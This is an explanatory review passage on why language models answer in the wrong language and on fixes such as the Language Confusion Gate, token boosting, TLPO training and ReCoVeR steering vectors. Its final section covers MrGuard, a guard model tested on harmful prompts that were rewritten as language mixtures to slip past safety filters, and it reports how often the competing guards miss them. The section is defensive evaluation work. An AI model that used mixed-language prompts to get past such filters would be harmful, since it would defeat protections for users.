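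Marchisio and colleagues also tried *beam search*, which develops several possible answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. Increasing the number of parallel answers from one to ten raised the monolingual WPR from 97.8% to 99.0% but lowered the cross-lingual LPR from 74.1% to 68.4%. These scores don't measure the quality of the answers themselves.

### The Language Confusion Gate

Retraining is expensive, so other researchers intervene while a trained model is generating text. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) began by examining confusion points in Qwen3-8B's translations. The wrong-language token was the most probable one 56.74% of the time, so always taking the most probable token doesn't solve the problem. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time, so blocking the wrong tokens would nearly always leave a suitable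 one. (The two figures would fit 80 and 140 out of 141 confusion points.)

The researchers traced part of the problem to how the model scores tokens. In the last step, it compares its hidden state h with a list of numbers e_i for each token:

z_i = |h| · |e_i| · cos(h, e_i)

The cosine measures how well a token fits, but a token can also score high because its vector is long (large |e_i|). Suppose |h| is 10. A Chinese token with vector length 1.5 and cosine 0.20 scores 3.0, and a Hebrew token with vector length 1.0 and cosine 0.28 scores 2.8, so the Chinese token scores higher although the Hebrew one fits better. Dividing each score by the vector's length reverses the order, to 2.0 and 2.8. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have vectors among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens for scripts other than Latin, Chinese and Japanese.

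The gate is a small neural network that reads the model's final hidden state. It works in four steps:

1. A program sorts the vocabulary into four groups: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, and everything else.
2. During training, the program divides the model's scores by the token lengths and notes which groups appear among the best candidates. The gate learns to predict those groups from about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages, while the model itself stays unchanged.
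3. When the model writes, the gate predicts which groups are acceptable for the next token.
4. If a token from another group could be chosen, the program blocks that group.

Several exceptions limit what the gate blocks. It never blocks symbols or the "everything else" group, and it always permits the group that the last word belongs to. It also blocks nothing if none of the model's likely candidates belongs to a group the gate predicted.

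| Model | Answers with stray Chinese or Japanese | Answers with stray Latin letters | Translation quality (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.5% → 0.1% | 12.1% → 2.0% | 12.1 → 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% → 0.4% | 8.4% → 2.9% | 11.3 → 12.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.0% → 0.0% | 4.4% → 0.4% | 13.2 → 13.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.2% → 0.1% | 1.0% → 0.5% | 16.9 → 17.1 |

The gate reduced stray Chinese and Japanese in Qwen3-8B much more than a warning in the prompt, which reduced it only to 4.2%. The gate changed accuracy on a test of multilingual knowledge by less than one percentage point in all four models. Qwen3-8B did slightly worse at programming with the gate, solving 84.4% of the problems within ten attempts, compared with 86.7% without it.

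The gate's larger drawback is that it also suppresses legitimate mixing. Among translations where Latin letters may be appropriate, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers containing them fell from 46.3% to 25.9%. That is about a third lower than the 38.4% of human reference translations that contain them, though Zhang and colleagues consider it not much lower. In a separate check, the gate allowed 86.7% of English words that people had judged natural and would have blocked the rest.

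The groups are also coarse. Korean and Ukrainian both belong to "everything else", so the gate would not have stopped the Ukrainian words in Llama's Korean answer. The gate also always allows the group of the last word, so it is better at preventing a switch to English than at ending one.

### Token boosting

The method of Ukarapol and colleagues needs no training. It adds a fixed number α to the score of every token whose characters belong to the target language's script. Suppose Thai tokens have a total probability of 40% and English tokens 60%. With α = 2, the odds of a Thai token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability becomes 83%. An adaptive version boosts the tokens only when the best candidate inside the script and the best one outside it have similar probabilities, so the model can still write an English term that is much more probable than any Thai token.

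The researchers tested both versions on Llama 3 8B's news summaries. The table shows the share of lines in the wrong language. Its second column is for a version of the model that other developers had trained on multilingual conversations.

| Language | Prompt names the language | Multilingual training | Boosting | Adaptive boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 4.10% | 2.30% | 0.44% | 0.38% |
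| Thai | 9.80% | 1.16% | 0.18% | 0.00% |
| Korean | 30.79% | 11.74% | 9.98% | 10.12% |
| French | 0.39% | 0.37% | 0.35% | 0.25% |

Naming the language in the prompt removed most of the errors described earlier. Boosting then helped considerably in Russian, Thai and Korean, but French had hardly any errors left to correct.

The summaries didn't get noticeably worse. Their overlap with reference summaries rose from 14.7% to 16.4% in Korean and fell from 29.8% to 29.7% in Hindi. Simple boosting didn't slow the model down, but the adaptive version made it about 27% slower.

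### Training at the point of error

Choo and colleagues train the model itself, but only at the positions where it makes a mistake. Their method, TLPO, has the model write an answer and finds the first token in an unwanted script. It then takes the 16 most probable tokens at that position, continues each by three more tokens to complete any characters split across tokens, and rewards each candidate according to whether the result contains the wrong script. It does not train on answers without a mistake.

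The size of the correction for each candidate is

A_i = p_i (R_i − μ) / Z

Here p_i is the candidate's probability, μ is the average reward weighted by probability, and Z scales the corrections so that their absolute values add up to 1. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 50% and a reward of −1, and two right ones have probabilities of 30% and 10% and a reward of +1. The corrections are then −0.5, +0.375 and +0.125. Training lowers the wrong token's probability and raises those of the right ones in proportion to their original values, so it should change the model's choice of words as little as possible.

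Choo and colleagues compared TLPO with instruction tuning and with DPO and ORPO, two kinds of preference tuning that evaluate whole answers. The averages below cover four small models and four languages. They measured accuracy on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and other subjects.

| Training | Answers that pass, English accepted | Accuracy | Answers that pass, English an error | Accuracy |
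|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 58.4% | 63.3% | 58.2% |
| Instruction tuning | 99.1% | 50.7% | 47.2% | 50.7% |
| DPO | 98.3% | 55.9% | 72.7% | 54.6% |
| ORPO | 97.3% | 55.1% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| TLPO | 99.2% | 58.1% | 77.6% | 56.2% |

TLPO had the best balance between answering in the right language and accuracy. However, instruction tuning may have lost some accuracy because it made the models imitate answers from an outside dataset, while the other methods used the models' own answers.

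TLPO reduced accuracy only slightly on average, but some losses were larger. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B for Arabic without treating English as an error, its average accuracy fell from 56.1% to 53.5%, and its accuracy on mathematics problems to be solved in Arabic fell from 74.9% to 65.2%. Treating all English as an error reduced accuracy more on average, possibly because models need English technical terms to reason well.

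### Scripts or languages

Suppose a user wants an answer in Croatian, and the next word should mean "bread". The Croatian word is *kruh*, and the usual Serbian word is *hleb*. Serbian in Latin letters uses the same alphabet as Croatian, so the Language Confusion Gate puts both words in its Latin group. TLPO's character test also accepts both.

Token boosting adds the same number to the score of every boosted token. Ukarapol and colleagues prove that this leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two boosted tokens unchanged. They present this as an advantage because it preserves the model's choice of words, but it also prevents boosting from making the Croatian *kruh* ("bread") more likely relative to its Serbian equivalent, *hleb*. The same limitation applies to French and English, although French was the only Latin-script language they tested.

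TLPO could in principle use a detector that recognises languages. But it evaluates each candidate from only a few tokens, and language identification is least reliable on such short texts. Multilingual training and few-shot prompting don't depend on script, but the benchmark Marchisio and colleagues used to test them has no Malay, Croatian or Serbian prompts.

### ReCoVeR's language vectors

One method does represent individual languages. Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, ran the same sentences in many languages through a model and averaged the hidden states for each language at every layer. They then subtracted the average over all languages. Since the sentences have the same content, the remainder r should mostly represent the language. To answer a German question in French, the program adds the French vector to the hidden states and subtracts the German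 one:

h′ = h + α (r_French − r_German) / |r_French − r_German|

When the question and the answer are in the same language, the program only adds that language's vector. The approach resembles script steering and, unlike editing individual neurons, needs no multilingual version of the model. A second version, ReCoVeR+, learns from 4,400 examples how to combine the vectors.

On the cross-lingual part of the Language Confusion Benchmark, the basic version raised the share of lines in the right language from 91.0% to 97.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 92.3% to 95.2% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 81.8% to 94.5% in Gemma 2 2B. On the monolingual part, it slightly lowered the scores of Qwen and Gemma. The largest gain came in a question-answering test with mostly non-English prompts, where Llama wrote 33.1% of its lines in the requested language without steering and 93.7% with it.

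Llama's accuracy on those questions rose from 16.6% to 25.4%. Some of the rise came just from Llama answering in the requested language more often, because the test marked answers in any other language wrong. When questions and answers were in the same language, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. On multiple-choice questions in five languages, it changed by at most 0.4 points.

Steering can also damage the writing in ways these scores don't measure. In one example, a German prompt asked for an answer in French about the star closest to Earth. The unsteered model answered in German and named Proxima Centauri. The steered model answered in French and correctly named the Sun, but its sentence was ungrammatical.

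The researchers scored ReCoVeR with language identification, so English lines in a French answer would lower its score. The benchmark includes Spanish and Portuguese, whose vectors were the most similar. Steering raised Llama's scores from 95.6% to 98.6% in Spanish and from 91.9% to 97.0% in Portuguese. Because the prompts were in English, the test doesn't show whether steering can turn a Portuguese answer into a Spanish one. A separate summarising test did pair Spanish with French.

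Turning one language into a close relative could be harder. Their vectors differ little, and the formula stretches the difference to a fixed length, which also magnifies any errors in it. A test with Croatian and Serbian would need both sets of sentences in Latin letters, because otherwise the vectors would partly represent the two scripts.

Steering helped much less with Indonesian than with Portuguese. Llama's score rose only from 89.3% to 90.1%, and Qwen's fell from 87.3% to 86.0%. The Indonesian vectors may be too similar to those of Malay, or the suspected detector errors with Indonesian may have lowered the scores. Sterz and colleagues tested neither Malay nor the Croatian-Serbian pair.

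### A filter for mixed-language prompts

A system can respond in the right language and still comply with a harmful request that mixes languages. In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) built a separate model that labels prompts as safe or unsafe and explains each label. They trained it from Llama 3.1 8B on about 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in other languages. GPT-4o-mini translated prompts into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and Russian and wrote explanations for the correct labels.

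After MrGuard learned to imitate these explanations, the researchers trained it by rewarding correct labels. They began with plain translations and gradually added versions with slang and references to local places and food. They measured a version's difficulty by translating it back into English and checking how much it differed from the original.

They then tested MrGuard on harmful prompts from MultiJail, an existing collection, after GPT-4 had rewritten the prompts as mixtures of languages. All the prompts are harmful, so a guard that called everything unsafe would get a perfect F1 score. When every prompt is harmful, the share that a guard catches is F1 / (2 − F1), which gives the approximate figures in the last column.

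| Guard model | F1, English prompts | F1, mixed prompts | Mixed prompts missed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MrGuard | 98.2% | 96.7% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner | 95.4% | 93.0% | 13% |
| WildGuard | 95.2% | 81.8% | 31% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 80.7% | 77.1% | 37% |
| DuoGuard | 90.6% | 71.2% | 45% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.7% | 45.6% | 70% |

MrGuard's F1 score fell by 1.5 points, but the share of harmful prompts it missed nearly doubled, from about 3.5% to 6.4%. It still performed best by a clear margin. GuardReasoner, the closest competitor, also explains its decisions but was trained only on English examples. MrGuard's lead fits the idea that multilingual examples help with mixed prompts, but the two models' training also differs in other ways.

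The differences were larger when the researchers placed a harmful prompt among harmless ones in languages with little training data. MrGuard's average F1 score fell from 96.5% to 92.4%, and Llama Guard 3's fell from 77.1% to 8.7%, meaning it caught only about one harmful prompt in twenty.

These tests included no harmless mixed-language prompts as a control, so they don't show how often MrGuard would block a bilingual user's ordinary question, such as "Where is the knjiga?"
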